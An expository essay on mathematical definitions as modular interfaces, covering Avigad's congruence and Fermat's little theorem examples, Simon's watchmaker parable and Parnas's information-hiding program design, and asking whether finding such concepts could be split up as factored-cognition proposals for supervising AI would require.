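# Mathematical Concepts as Interfaces That Make Later Work Modular

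## Interfaces, modules and the claim under test

A system is modular if it divides into pieces with few connections between them. Engineers want cars, computers and programs to be modular so that people can repair or improve one piece without changing the rest. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2017) argued in *Modularity in mathematics* that mathematical knowledge is modular too. If he is right, a good definition saves later mathematicians work, because they can prove new things without reworking it. It would still be an open question how people find good definitions, and whether a crowd could find one if each member did only a little of the work. The answer also matters outside mathematics, because one proposal for supervising AI systems depends on splitting hard thinking into small pieces.

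### Modules, interfaces and dependencies

A module is a part of a program, product or theory that depends on the other parts only in limited, stated ways. Its interface is what users of the module may rely on. Two parts have a dependency when a change in one may force a change in the other.

An electric kettle and a power station are modules in this sense. The kettle's maker relies on the interface, which consists of the voltage, the frequency of the current and the shape of the socket. The maker need not know whether the station runs on gas or uranium, and the electricity company can switch between them without telling kettle owners. Software engineers call this information hiding, David Parnas's 1972 term for dividing a system so that each module hides one design decision from the other modules.

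Design rules are decisions that designers fix early and publicly so that the rest of a design can vary. For example, the mains voltage had to be set before anyone could sell an electric kettle. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, the business scholars Baldwin and Clark distinguish "visible" modules, which embody design rules, from "hidden" modules, whose designers must follow the rules but can otherwise choose freely without affecting anyone else.

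An interface leaks when its users must look at a detail that it should have hidden. For example, some bedside clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains current, so they run slow when the grid's frequency drops, and their owners have to learn about the grid to understand why.

The real numbers are a mathematical example. They are the numbers on a continuous line, which include the fractions and the numbers that fill the gaps between them, such as √2 and π. Students use real numbers for years before learning a definition, and there are at least two standard ones. The first defines a real number as a Dedekind cut, a division of all the fractions into a lower and an upper class, with everything in the lower class smaller than everything in the upper. The lower class for √2 contains the negative fractions and all other fractions whose square is less than 2. The second definition uses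 Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another, such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, .... Two sequences represent the same real number if the difference between them shrinks to zero.

For most purposes the choice is irrelevant, as Avigad notes, and textbooks usually decline to make it. What mathematicians rely on is a short list of properties:

- One can add, subtract, multiply and divide real numbers by the usual rules.
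- One can put them in order, and the order fits the arithmetic.
- There are no gaps: if a nonempty set of real numbers has an upper bound, it has a least upper bound.

Any two systems with all these properties match number for number, so the list pins the real numbers down completely. It is their interface.

To prove that some positive number has the square 2, take the set of all positive numbers whose square is less than 2. This set is bounded above by 2, so it has a least upper bound, s. If s² were less than 2, some slightly larger number would also have a square below 2, so s would not be an upper bound. If s² were more than 2, some slightly smaller number would still be an upper bound, so s would not be the least. Therefore s² = 2. No step uses a cut or a sequence, so the proof would also hold for a third construction of the real numbers.

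Someone does have to prove once that the cuts or the sequences have the properties on the list. Which parts are hard depends on the construction. With cuts, the least upper bound is easy to get by taking the union of the lower classes, but multiplication is awkward because negative numbers need separate handling. With sequences, one multiplies term by term, but the least upper bound takes more work. People who use the real numbers don't have to deal with any of this.

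Theorems have interfaces too. Anyone can use Fermat's last theorem knowing only its statement and that someone has proved it. A useful interface for a definition also has to include some proved properties. If we know only that an operation takes two whole numbers and returns a third, it could be addition or the greatest common divisor. Avigad concedes that "interface" has no single meaning in mathematics, but it has none in computer science either, and programmers still seem able to work with the idea.

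He defines dependency more exactly, saying that one definition depends on another if its text mentions the other by name. The formula for the area of a circle mentions π and multiplication, so it depends directly on both. It depends only indirectly on whatever the definition of π mentions. The point of modularity is that a person working on circles can leave those indirect dependencies to somebody else.

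### Simon's two watchmakers

The classic source for these ideas is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the parts of a subsystem interact strongly with one another and only weakly with everything outside. The paper predates the current vocabulary and never uses the word "modular".

His example is a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The temperatures start out uneven. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. So in the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the cubicles in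 each room have evened out, one thermometer reading per room is enough to describe the building, so that reading is in effect the room's interface.

Simon thought that systems built from subsystems are common because they are the ones that have time to form, and he illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them both with telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again, so he loses his shop. Hora prospers because he designed his watch so that ten parts make a stable subassembly, ten of these make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make the watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

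The size of the difference follows from a little algebra. Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part, and let E(n) be the average number of additions he attempts before he gets n parts together without a break. To get there he must first get n − 1 parts together and then attempt one more addition, which with probability p sends him back to the start:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)

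Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus needs E(1,000) additions for each watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs 111 × E(10) additions.

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus, additions per watch | Hora, additions per watch | Tempus's work as a multiple of Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
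| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2.3 million | about 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon himself put the last ratio at about 4,000, counting five parts for every attempt Hora makes at a subassembly. Attempts interrupted by the telephone do use about five parts, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and those use ten. The factor-of-two difference does not affect his argument, and he warned against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biological evolution, his main interest.

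The other rows matter more here. If the telephone never rings, Hora is slower than Tempus because he has 110 extra pieces to fit. Subassemblies slow down anyone who can work undisturbed. They start to save time when the usual stretch between interruptions is about as long as the job, and they become indispensable when that stretch is much shorter.

Simon extended the argument to problem solving, including the search for a proof of a difficult theorem. He suggested that a partial result that represents recognizable progress plays the role of the stable subassembly. He compared two safes, each with ten dials of a hundred settings. If the lock is sound, a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can work on one dial at a time and would need only about 500. A lemma is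 like a dial that has clicked, because it stays proved even if work on the theorem is interrupted.

But the parable begins after Hora has designed his watch. Simon does not say how long the design took, or whether Hora could have worked it out between phone calls. The clicks also take no work to produce, because they come from a fault in the lock. Both stories are good evidence that stable parts save labor, but they leave out how the parts are discovered.

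### Factored cognition and HCH

Some AI researchers want to deliberately put thinkers in the watchmakers' position. Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can split hard reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organization that studied the idea, begins with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If every copy then delegates to 100 more, the two rounds bring in 10,100 copies and roughly 2,500 hours of thought, though nobody has thought for longer than fifteen minutes.

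HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's name for the same arrangement without a limit on the rounds. Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, describes it as an infinite tree of people in boxes who split the questions they receive, pass the parts to other people in boxes, and get answers back. In a stronger version, the people can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. A node is one worker in such a tree, with limited time and limited messages.

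This matters for AI oversight because it might let people check work too large for any one of them. In Christiano's scheme, as Zhu describes it, a team of assistants whom the overseer already trusts examines a newly trained system's reasoning at random intervals but very thoroughly. Together they are strong enough to catch the system out even where a single assistant would not be. According to a 2022 tutorial from Ought, factoring also makes the reasoning of language models explicit, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the final result.

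All of this works only if hard thinking can be divided into pieces that a node can manage. Zhu tells doubters that it can: "All difficult and creative insights stem from chains of smaller and easier insights."

### The claim, and three ways to read it

A conceptual step is finding a definition or interface that lets people divide later work. The first part of the claim under test is that a good concept makes later proofs local, so that a person can prove the next lemma from the interface alone, as in the proof about √2. The second part is that people cannot divide the work of finding the concept in the same way.

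One could accept that concepts make proofs local and still agree with Zhu about where concepts come from. It would count against locality if users kept having to reopen a definition, and against the indivisibility of the conceptual step if several people had assembled a concept from small contributions without any of them seeing the whole.

"Indivisible" could mean that the whole step has to happen in one person's head, or that it cannot be done in short sessions by workers who each start with only what earlier workers wrote down. Two mathematicians who work out a definition together over months would refute the first claim but not the second. Sole authorship does not show that long sessions are necessary either, since an amateur might work out the step alone in fifteen minutes a day over twenty years. Even he would be only partial evidence for the tree, because he would remember his earlier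 sessions, while a node has only the notes.

Or it could mean that nobody can state the step in advance as a subtask. In a weak sense one always can, by asking a colleague to "find a better definition". Zhu divides up a mathematics problem in much this way, into thinking of possible approaches and then trying each of them. The thinking breaks down further into looking at features of the problem and asking whether one has solved anything similar. "Prove that this set has a least upper bound" is a subtask in a stronger sense, because the worker knows what to deliver and whoever asked for it can recognize it. It is much less clear whether anyone can ask for a missing concept in that stronger sense before having it. If nobody can, somebody might still stumble on the concept while doing another small task.

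Each great definition has one person's name on it, but this is rather weak evidence against HCH, whose nodes are all copies of one person. A need for long, unbroken thought would be far more damaging to factored cognition. Dates alone cannot establish that need, because a concept that took fifty years to appear may have required fifty years of work, or only a few weeks of work at the end of a long period when nobody was looking for it.

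Number theory, software, computer design, formal proof and AI research all offer cases on which to try the claim, and the same questions apply to each:

- Who found the interface, and how long did it take? It matters whether they worked alone, in what sort of stretches, and whether anybody had asked for the thing they found.
- How did they pass it on? A definition that fits on a page can travel between nodes, and one that takes a year beside its inventor to absorb cannot.
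- What could later workers ignore?
- Where did somebody have to reopen the hidden detail, and was it to repair the interface or to do something that the interface did not allow?

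## Congruences and groups as interfaces in number theory

Avigad takes both of his fully worked examples from elementary number theory. In each, he compares a proof that works through the details with one that relies on an interface. The examples are small enough to check by hand, so readers can see exactly which details the interface removes and what removing them requires.

### From programs to proofs

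On his account, a modular system has four properties: its components depend on one another, each component's function can be described without explaining how it works, the dependencies between components are few and run through precise interfaces, and the dependencies within a component are hidden from the outside. Modules often contain smaller modules, but he does not require this. Modular systems are easier to repair, understand and test. Different people can build the parts at the same time, and the parts can be reused elsewhere.

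Avigad extends the idea of modularity from programs to mathematics by way of formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check, and its users already call their proofs "code". In Lean, numbers, propositions and proofs are all expressions, and every expression has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the proposition it proves. As in any program, an expression depends on the names it mentions, so one can ask whether a formal proof is modular in the same sense as a program. The comparison is looser for ordinary proofs, because textbooks leave much for the reader to fill in and many of the dependencies are unstated. Avigad offers the comparison as a heuristic and thinks mathematics would be modular even if nobody had invented proof assistants.

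One large project gives some support to the comparison. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major result about finite groups. The team's report had fifteen authors, including Avigad. Preliminary theories that other projects could reuse made up almost 80 percent of the proof's text, and getting these libraries right took more time than anything else. The team had to keep consolidating them after writing new material. Software engineers call this refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. The team had a complete paper proof at the start but did not yet have the right interfaces.

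Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compare a theorem to a function in a program. The theorem's statement, which is its interface, corresponds to the function's type, and its proof corresponds to the function's body. Mathematicians often package the proved properties that a definition's interface needs as an algebraic structure. An ordered field, for example, is any system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and an order that obey the usual rules. The fractions and the real numbers are both ordered fields. A theorem proved from the rules alone, such as that no square is negative, holds in both systems and in any other system shown to obey the rules. Adding one requirement to this interface, that there are no gaps, singles out the real numbers.

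### Congruence with and without its definition

An integer m divides an integer w if w = mz for some integer z. Two integers x and y are congruent modulo m, written x ≡ y (mod m), if m divides x − y. People use congruence modulo 7 to work out days of the week. Since 1,000 = 142 × 7 + 6, the day 1,000 days from now falls on the same weekday as the day six days from now.

Avigad's first example is the claim that if x ≡ y (mod m), then x³ + 3x + 7 ≡ y³ + 3y + 7 (mod m). One way to prove it is to open up the definitions. By assumption x = y + mz for some z, so

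x³ + 3x + 7 = (y + mz)³ + 3(y + mz) + 7

= y³ + 3y²mz + 3ym²z² + m³z³ + 3y + 3mz + 7

= (y³ + 3y + 7) + m(3y²z + 3ymz² + m²z³ + 3z)

The two expressions therefore differ by m times the last bracket. For instance, if m = 7, x = 17 and y = 3, then z = 2, the expressions equal 4,971 and 43, and the bracket equals 704. The difference between the expressions is 4,928, which equals 7 × 704.

Logicians call "for some z" an existential quantifier, and call a number that makes the claim true a witness. The definition of "divides" hides the witness, so someone who learns that 7 divides 4,928 does not learn that the witness is 704. The direct proof carries a witness through every line, although no witness appears in the claim to be proved. If x³ is replaced by x³⁰, the expansion of (y + mz)³⁰ has 31 terms, with coefficients as large as 155,117,520.

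The other proof starts from five facts about divisibility:

1. Every integer divides itself.
2. If u divides v and v divides w, then u divides w.
3. If u divides both v and w, then u divides v + w.
4. If u divides v, then u divides every multiple of v.
5. Every integer divides 0.

Proving these facts requires witnesses. For the third, v = us and w = ut for some s and t, so v + w = u(s + t). After that, we don't need to produce witnesses again. Suppose x ≡ y (mod m). Then m divides x − y, so by the fourth fact it divides (x − y)z, which means xz ≡ yz. If also x′ ≡ y′, then xx′ ≡ yx′ ≡ yy′, because m divides both differences and therefore their sum. In the same way, x + x′ ≡ y + y′. So we can add and multiply congruences just like equations. It follows that x³ ≡ y³ and 3x ≡ 3y, and adding these to 7 ≡ 7 proves the claim. For x³⁰, we can use the multiplication rule 29 times, or prove once by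 induction that it works for any power. The same argument works for every polynomial with integer coefficients.

Avigad grants that this proof is no shorter than the first if one counts the preliminaries. Like Hora's subassemblies, the preliminaries are extra pieces that reduce later work.

The direct proof is a weak basis for comparison, though, because a shorter proof also avoids congruences. Since x³ − y³ = (x − y)(x² + xy + y²), the two expressions differ by (x − y)(x² + xy + y² + 3). Since m divides x − y, it also divides this product, by the fourth fact on the list. The same method works for x³⁰, because x − y divides xⁿ − yⁿ for every n. Comparing 31 terms with a one-line argument therefore exaggerates how much work the rules for congruence save here. Most of the saving comes at the level of divisibility, from not having to track the witness of "m divides x − y", and the factoring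 proof has the same advantage.

A tenant who pays rent by the week cares about the hidden number, 142 weeks, and can recover it by division. Other definitions hide information that is harder to recover, such as the rate of convergence to a limit. Avigad says it is often unclear what to hide and what to leave visible. He treats the choice as a design decision that requires mathematical judgment and can be revised, and he gives no procedure for making it.

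On the usual logical view, summarized in *Definitions in practice* (Coumans and Consoli, 2023), definitions such as those of congruence and group don't let mathematicians prove anything new, and every sentence that uses them can be rewritten without them. They only save labor. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much labor definitions save in Mathlib, Lean's main library. It measures the length of each item as written and again with every name replaced by its definition, down to primitive terms. The written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions lie underneath, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 primitive terms. This counts a definition again every time it occurs, so it overstates how much a reader would have to learn, but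 it is a fair measure of what mathematicians would have to write without names for things.

### Euler's proof and the coset proof

Fermat's little theorem states that if a prime number p does not divide an integer a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). For example, if p = 7 and a = 2, then 2⁶ = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1. Fermat knew the result, and Leonhard Euler published a proof in 1761. Euler had no sign for congruence, and Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced one forty years later.

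Euler looked at the remainders that the powers of a leave on division by p, where p is a prime that does not divide a. For p = 7 and a = 2, the powers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ... leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, ..., which repeat in a cycle of three. Let λ be the length of this cycle, which is the smallest positive exponent for which a^λ leaves the remainder 1. If λ divides p − 1, then a^(p−1) is a power of a^λ, so it also leaves the remainder 1, which is Fermat's little theorem. In the example, 2⁶ = (2³)² ≡ 1² = 1 (mod 7).

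To show that λ always divides p − 1, one arranges the p − 1 nonzero remainders in rows of length λ. The powers of a fill the first row. If any remainder is missing, pick one and multiply the whole first row by it to get the next. With p = 7 and a = 2, the number 3 is missing from the first row:

| Row starts with | times 1 | times 2 | times 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 (from 12) |

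Two rows of three use up all six remainders, so 3 divides 6. In general, one has to check that a new row repeats no remainder and shares none with earlier rows.

Euler's argument that the second row is new goes like this. Let k be the missing remainder, and suppose that some entry a^μ·k in the second row has the same remainder as a power a^α. One can take α to be larger than μ, since the powers go round in a cycle. Then p divides

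a^α − a^μ·k = a^μ(a^(α−μ) − k)

Because p is prime and does not divide a^μ, it must divide the bracketed factor. Then k is the remainder of a^(α−μ), so k was in the first row, a contradiction. In the English translation that Avigad quotes, this first stage takes 32 lines, and the proof of the theorem ends on line 127.

The modern proof uses groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set and obeys three rules:

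- (gh)k = g(hk) for all members g, h and k.
- Some member, written 1, leaves every other member unchanged when combined with it.
- Every member g has an inverse g⁻¹, which combines with it to give 1.

The nonzero remainders modulo 7 form a group under multiplication. The inverse of 2 is 4, since 2 × 4 = 8 leaves the remainder 1. Likewise, 3 and 5 are inverses, and 6 is its own inverse. The nonzero remainders modulo 6 do not form a group under multiplication, because 2 × 3 leaves the remainder 0.

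A subgroup is a subset that is a group in its own right, such as H = {1, 2, 4} inside the remainders modulo 7. If k is any member of a group G with a subgroup H, the coset Hk consists of all the products hk with h in H. The rows of the table are cosets. The proof takes three steps:

1. If Hk and Hr have a member in common, then k belongs to Hr. The common member equals h₁k and also h₂r, for some h₁ and h₂ in H. Multiplying by the inverse of h₁ gives k = h₁⁻¹h₂r, and h₁⁻¹h₂ is in H. So a row that starts with a missing member shares nothing with the earlier rows.
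2. Each coset has as many members as H. If h₁k = h₂k, multiplying by the inverse of k gives h₁ = h₂, so there are no repeats.
3. If G is finite, one runs out of missing members after some number of rows, say n. Then G has n times as many members as H.

For the remainders modulo p, this means that p − 1 = nλ, and Fermat's little theorem follows.

People often call this proof "implicit" in Euler's, and the first step is recognizably his. He cancels a^μ where the modern proof multiplies by an inverse. But he can cancel only because p is prime, and he has to say so each time. The coset proof uses the primality of p to show that the remainders form a group, and after that p need not appear again until the last line.

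The three steps use only the fact that G is a group, so they prove a much more general result, Lagrange's theorem: in any finite group, the number of members of a subgroup divides the number of members of the group. Unlike Euler's calculation as he wrote it, the theorem applies even where there is no arithmetic. For example, the rearrangements produced by turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube form a group with 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 members. Repeatedly turning the right face and then the top face a quarter turn clockwise returns a solved cube to its starting position after 105 rounds, and 105 divides the number of members of the group. Since 13 does not divide it, no sequence of turns restores the cube for the first time on its thirteenth repetition.

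However, Euler generalized his theorem without groups. If n is any whole number above 1, the remainders modulo n that share no factor with n other than 1 also form a group under multiplication. For n = 10 they are 1, 3, 7 and 9. There are four of them, so the fourth power of each ends in 1, as in 3⁴ = 81 and 7⁴ = 2,401. Euler published this general version in 1763, two years after the original. He evidently understood his proof well enough to see which properties of p it needed. With the group rules written down, a reader can generalize the proof without understanding it as well as Euler did, and can also apply it to cases he was not considering.

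### Why clarifying abstractions get reused

The inventor of an algebraic abstraction may care only about its first use, even though mathematicians usually praise such abstractions for their generality. Richard Dedekind introduced ideals, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by any number in the system, to improve on a theory of Ernst Kummer's. He was clearly pleased with them before he had any other application. In 1882 he and Heinrich Weber extended the idea from numbers to functions, and ideals are now used across algebraic geometry and functional analysis. Avigad asks whether it is a coincidence that abstractions introduced to clarify one proof so often prove useful elsewhere.

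He thinks the two benefits have a common cause. A good interface leaves out information that the argument does not need. The reader then has less to keep track of, and because the argument cannot depend on what was left out, it holds wherever the remaining assumptions do. In the coset proof, for example, forgetting that the members of G are remainders makes each step easier to check and also lets the proof apply to a Rubik's Cube. He and Rebecca Morris had found the same combination of benefits in *Character and object* (2014), a study of how later mathematicians treated the characters in one of Dirichlet's theorems.

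This explains why a clarified proof can apply elsewhere, but not why there should be anything else for it to apply to. Groups appear throughout mathematics, but another set of rules might clarify a proof just as well and have only one interesting example. Few people would ever hear of those rules, so the familiar cases are the ones that became widely used.

A proof can also be clear without its parts being reusable. A Lean user who needs an intermediate fact can prove it as a separate lemma or state and prove it inside a longer proof. Either way a reader can take the proof in pieces, but only the separate lemma can be used in other proofs. Asher and Pellegrino found 0.21 inline facts per theorem in Mathlib and 0.89 in its archive of one-off proofs, which the same community writes and reviews. Four libraries written by AI had between 0.81 and 3.22. The comparison between Mathlib and its archive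 is more informative here because the community of authors is roughly the same, though the subject matter is not. Mathlib's contributors seem to put more effort into making pieces reusable when they expect someone to reuse them.

### Reading a proof and finding one

Modularity might make it easier to read someone else's proof or to find one yourself. Avigad mostly analyzes reading, which he considers the more straightforward task. If you know what type of object you are looking at, you know which theorems might apply to it. Well-organized background knowledge lets you retrieve the right fact quickly, and definitions that suppress irrelevant details leave you with fewer things to hold in mind. He adds that reading and finding overlap, because readers constantly have to rediscover small steps that the author skipped. Interfaces help people find proofs in that limited sense. For example, anyone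 who knows the rules for congruence can see at once how to deal with x³⁰.

He does not try to explain where the interfaces come from. He analyzes what can be written down, mainly definitions, theorems and proofs, and mostly sets aside concepts, methods and intuitions because "we do not yet have good ways of talking about these things". His second example takes the group axioms as given. His argument therefore supports the first half of the claim under test, that a good concept makes later proofs local, but leaves open whether people can divide the work of finding the concept.

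Some of the history he sketches bears on that question. Gauss worked out how to compose two quadratic forms, expressions such as ax² + bxy + cy², into a third. He then needed a long and very difficult calculation to show that (gh)k = g(hk) for this operation. Mathematicians now say that classes of these forms make up a group, but Gauss published his theory in 1801, before there were axioms for groups. Dirichlet, Kummer, Dedekind and others spent much of the century making the theory manageable. They shared the conceptual work, but each of them seems to have had to master much of Gauss's theory first, which is far more than answering one small question about it. The resulting concepts also leave out information about how to calculate, and other mathematicians have since built computational theories to recover it.

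A later essay, *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026), gives more weight to discovery. Avigad cites Bernhard Riemann's definition of the complex zeta function, which opened the way to the 1896 proofs of the prime number theorem, a law describing how primes thin out among large numbers. He argues that philosophers need to explain how writing down a definition can itself be a substantial achievement. He also points out that auxiliary definitions and lemmas can make proofs much shorter, but that programs which search for proofs by applying symbolic rules are bad at finding them. This shows that one kind of small-step search does poorly at inventing interfaces, though other kinds might do better.

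The most detailed published response, Hamami and Morris's *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2019), extends his argument. It describes the plan behind a proof as a tree, with the theorem at the root and each branching replacing a goal with more specific ones. Any subtree can serve as a module that states the goal at its top and hides how to reach it. Hamami and Morris point out that the mathematician Uri Leron and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport had each proposed writing proofs this way, with the main line at the top level and the details lower down. In a follow-up, *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), they argue that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan.

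They say little about how people choose the branches, but they work through one hard case. For nonnegative numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, ..., not all zero, with a finite sum, Carleman's inequality states that the sum of the geometric means (a₁a₂⋯aₙ)^(1/n) over all n is less than e (about 2.718) times the sum of the numbers. George Pólya's proof starts by defining c₁, c₂, c₃, ... so that c₁c₂⋯cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ for every n. The rest of the proof is routine, but as Pólya himself admitted, this definition seems unmotivated.

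Hamami and Morris retrace how he got there. The obvious tool is the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. Used directly, it fails, because it bounds the total by a sum in which each aₖ is multiplied by 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + ⋯, which is infinite. The two kinds of mean are close only when the numbers are nearly equal, and the aₙ may be very unequal. So Pólya multiplied them by unknown factors cₙ to even them out, and ran the argument again. Now each aₖ was multiplied by cₖ times the sum, over all n from k upward, of

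1 / (n(c₁c₂⋯cₙ)^(1/n))

If c₁c₂⋯cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ, each term becomes 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1). Neighboring terms cancel, so the sum equals 1/k. The multiplier of aₖ is then cₖ/k = (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than e.

Zhu could fairly call this a chain of small insights. Each step fits in a few lines, and a second person could have picked up the work from Pólya's notes after the first attempt failed. Pólya could not have asked for the definition at the start, because he learned what the cₙ had to do only by trying the rest of the proof without them. After that, he could have made a precise request for factors that make this sum easy to evaluate. Euler's proof of Fermat's theorem, by contrast, was already complete, so he had no reason to ask anyone for the group axioms.

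## Parnas's two designs for an index program

Avigad took his idea of an interface from software engineering, where the classic argument for it is Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas complained that advocates of modular programming usually gave no criteria for how to divide a program. He compared two ways of dividing the same small program. One is much better than the other, although both give each programmer a manageable piece of work with a well-defined interface.

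### The task

The program makes a keyword-in-context index, which lists each title under every word in it, so that a reader who remembers one word can find the title. It moves the first word of a line to the end, repeats this until every word has had a turn at the front, and prints the resulting "circular shifts" of all the lines in alphabetical order. Take these three lines as input:

1. birds of prey
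2. wild birds
3. sea fishing

They have 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 shifts, so the output is:

1. birds of prey
2. birds wild
3. fishing sea
4. of prey birds
5. prey birds of
6. sea fishing
7. wild birds

A good programmer could write this program in a week or two, so nobody needs to divide the work. Parnas asked his readers to treat it as a large project anyway.

### One module for each step

The first design follows the order of processing:

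- **Input** reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (a fixed-size unit of memory). It puts a special character after each word of text and keeps a table of where each line starts.
- **Circular shift** makes a table of the shifts. For each one it records the line number and the address of the first character.
- **Alphabetizer** makes a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
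- **Output** prints the index from the sorted table and the stored lines.
- **Master control** runs the other four in turn.

With a slash as the special character, memory would hold "birds/of/prey/wild/birds/sea/fishing/". The entry for "prey birds of" is (1, 10), because it comes from line 1 and its first letter is the tenth character. To print it, the output module must start at character 10, read to the end of line 1 and go back to character 1. Whoever writes that module must know about the packing, the special character and the table of line starts. If the team stopped packing characters, character 10 would move from the third machine word to the tenth, and the output module would print nonsense until somebody rewrote it.

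### One module for each decision

In the second design, modules exchange information by calling one another's functions:

- **Line storage** holds the text. CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r, so CHAR(1, 3, 2) is the "r" in "prey". Other functions store characters, count words and delete lines.
- **Input** reads the lines and calls line storage to store them.
- **Circular shifter** behaves like a second store that contains all the shifts. CSCHAR(s, w, c) returns character c of word w in shift s.
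- **Alphabetizer** has a function ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes in place i alphabetically.
- **Output** prints the lines or shifts.
- **Master control** does much the same job as before.

The shifter numbers the shifts line by line, beginning with the original line each time, so "birds wild" is shift 5. To print the second entry of the index, the output module calls ITH(2), which returns 5, and then reads the letters with CSCHAR(5, 1, 1), CSCHAR(5, 1, 2) and so on. The author of the output module doesn't need to know whether the shifter keeps all seven shifts in memory or keeps none and finds the first letter of shift 5 by calling CHAR(2, 2, 1).

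Parnas used information hiding as the criterion for this design. Line storage hides how the program stores text, the shifter hides whether the shifts are stored in memory, and the alphabetizer hides when the sorting happens. Parnas pointed out that the two designs could conceivably produce identical running programs, with the same data formats and algorithms. The designs would still differ in how much each programmer has to know.

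### Five likely changes

Parnas listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change:

| Decision | Modules affected in the first design | Modules affected in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | All five | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | All five | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of writing them out | Circular shift, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
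| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

In total, the first design requires sixteen rewrites and the second requires five. The count somewhat favors the second design because Parnas both drew up the list of changes and designed the modules, but the reason for the difference is clear. In the first design the interfaces are the tables in memory, so changing a decision about the tables affects every module that uses them.

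In the first design, the groups have to design the tables together before they can work separately, and Parnas expected this joint effort to be a major part of the job. In the second design, they mainly have to agree on function names and input types, so they can start working separately much earlier.

Parnas thought that most programmers would divide the program roughly into the obvious subtasks of reading, shifting, sorting and printing. A worker with fifteen minutes to delegate the job, as in Ought's thought experiment, would probably do the same, because those steps are in the task description. The decisions likely to change aren't in the description, so someone has to know them from experience with similar programs. Parnas recommended first listing the difficult or changeable decisions, then designing a module to hide each one. This makes the division itself easier to delegate, because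 one can ask several people for such a list, though they would still need the experience.

His own team followed it, dividing a translator for a small programming language by hidden decisions. They unexpectedly found that the same division worked for a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and for several kinds of interpreter, which carry out a program as they read it. Many of the routines needed only slight changes. A division by steps would not have carried over, because compilers and interpreters work in different steps. Dedekind's ideals likewise turned out to have uses beyond their original purpose.

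### How Parnas found the criterion

Parnas (2002), in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, described how he arrived at the idea. In 1969 he took a year's leave from his university to work for Philips in the Netherlands, where he found the software ugly. His manager asked what principle the designs violated, and Parnas couldn't say.

At lunch one day, a compiler writer named Jan asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file meant, because he had to generate code for it. On a napkin, Johan drew the layout of a control block, the record where the system kept the details it needed. Parnas told them they would be sorry but could not suggest an alternative. Jan's team filed the napkin and worked from copies of it. Johan later changed the layout but forgot about the napkin, and the two products failed when the teams put them together.

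About a year after that lunch, Parnas had to teach a course in software engineering and designed a project with five modules. He assigned each module to four students, who each had to write a different but interchangeable version, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The students didn't know which combinations he would test, so they couldn't rely on the details of anyone else's version. Parnas had to write interfaces that all four versions of a module could satisfy. He tested 25 random combinations, and all of them eventually ran. He now knew that Johan should have given Jan an interface to a module that hid the control block.

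Even then he thought the key was the notation he had used to specify the interfaces, and he published an article about that first. He realized only after several discussions with its readers that the notation would not have worked with a conventional division into modules. He submitted the 1972 paper in August 1971, about two years after his leave began.

In this case somebody did ask for the missing concept in advance. The manager wanted a criterion, and Parnas could have recognized one, because it had to separate the designs he admired from the others and explain why an engineer should care. But he couldn't tell from the request where to look, and he found the answer while working on a different problem, how to make students' programs interchangeable. Nothing in his account suggests that he needed long, unbroken stretches of thought. He did need to connect a lunch, a failed product and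 a class that were months apart, and he had been present at all three. A node in a tree would have had to rely on somebody's notes. Few people would write down a vague unease about a napkin, so the node might not have found the connection there.

Parnas's examples had only one copy of each hidden data structure. Barbara Liskov, John Guttag and others then improved the idea when they saw that programmers might want many copies, which they could use like ordinary numbers. Programmers call data structures of this kind abstract data types.

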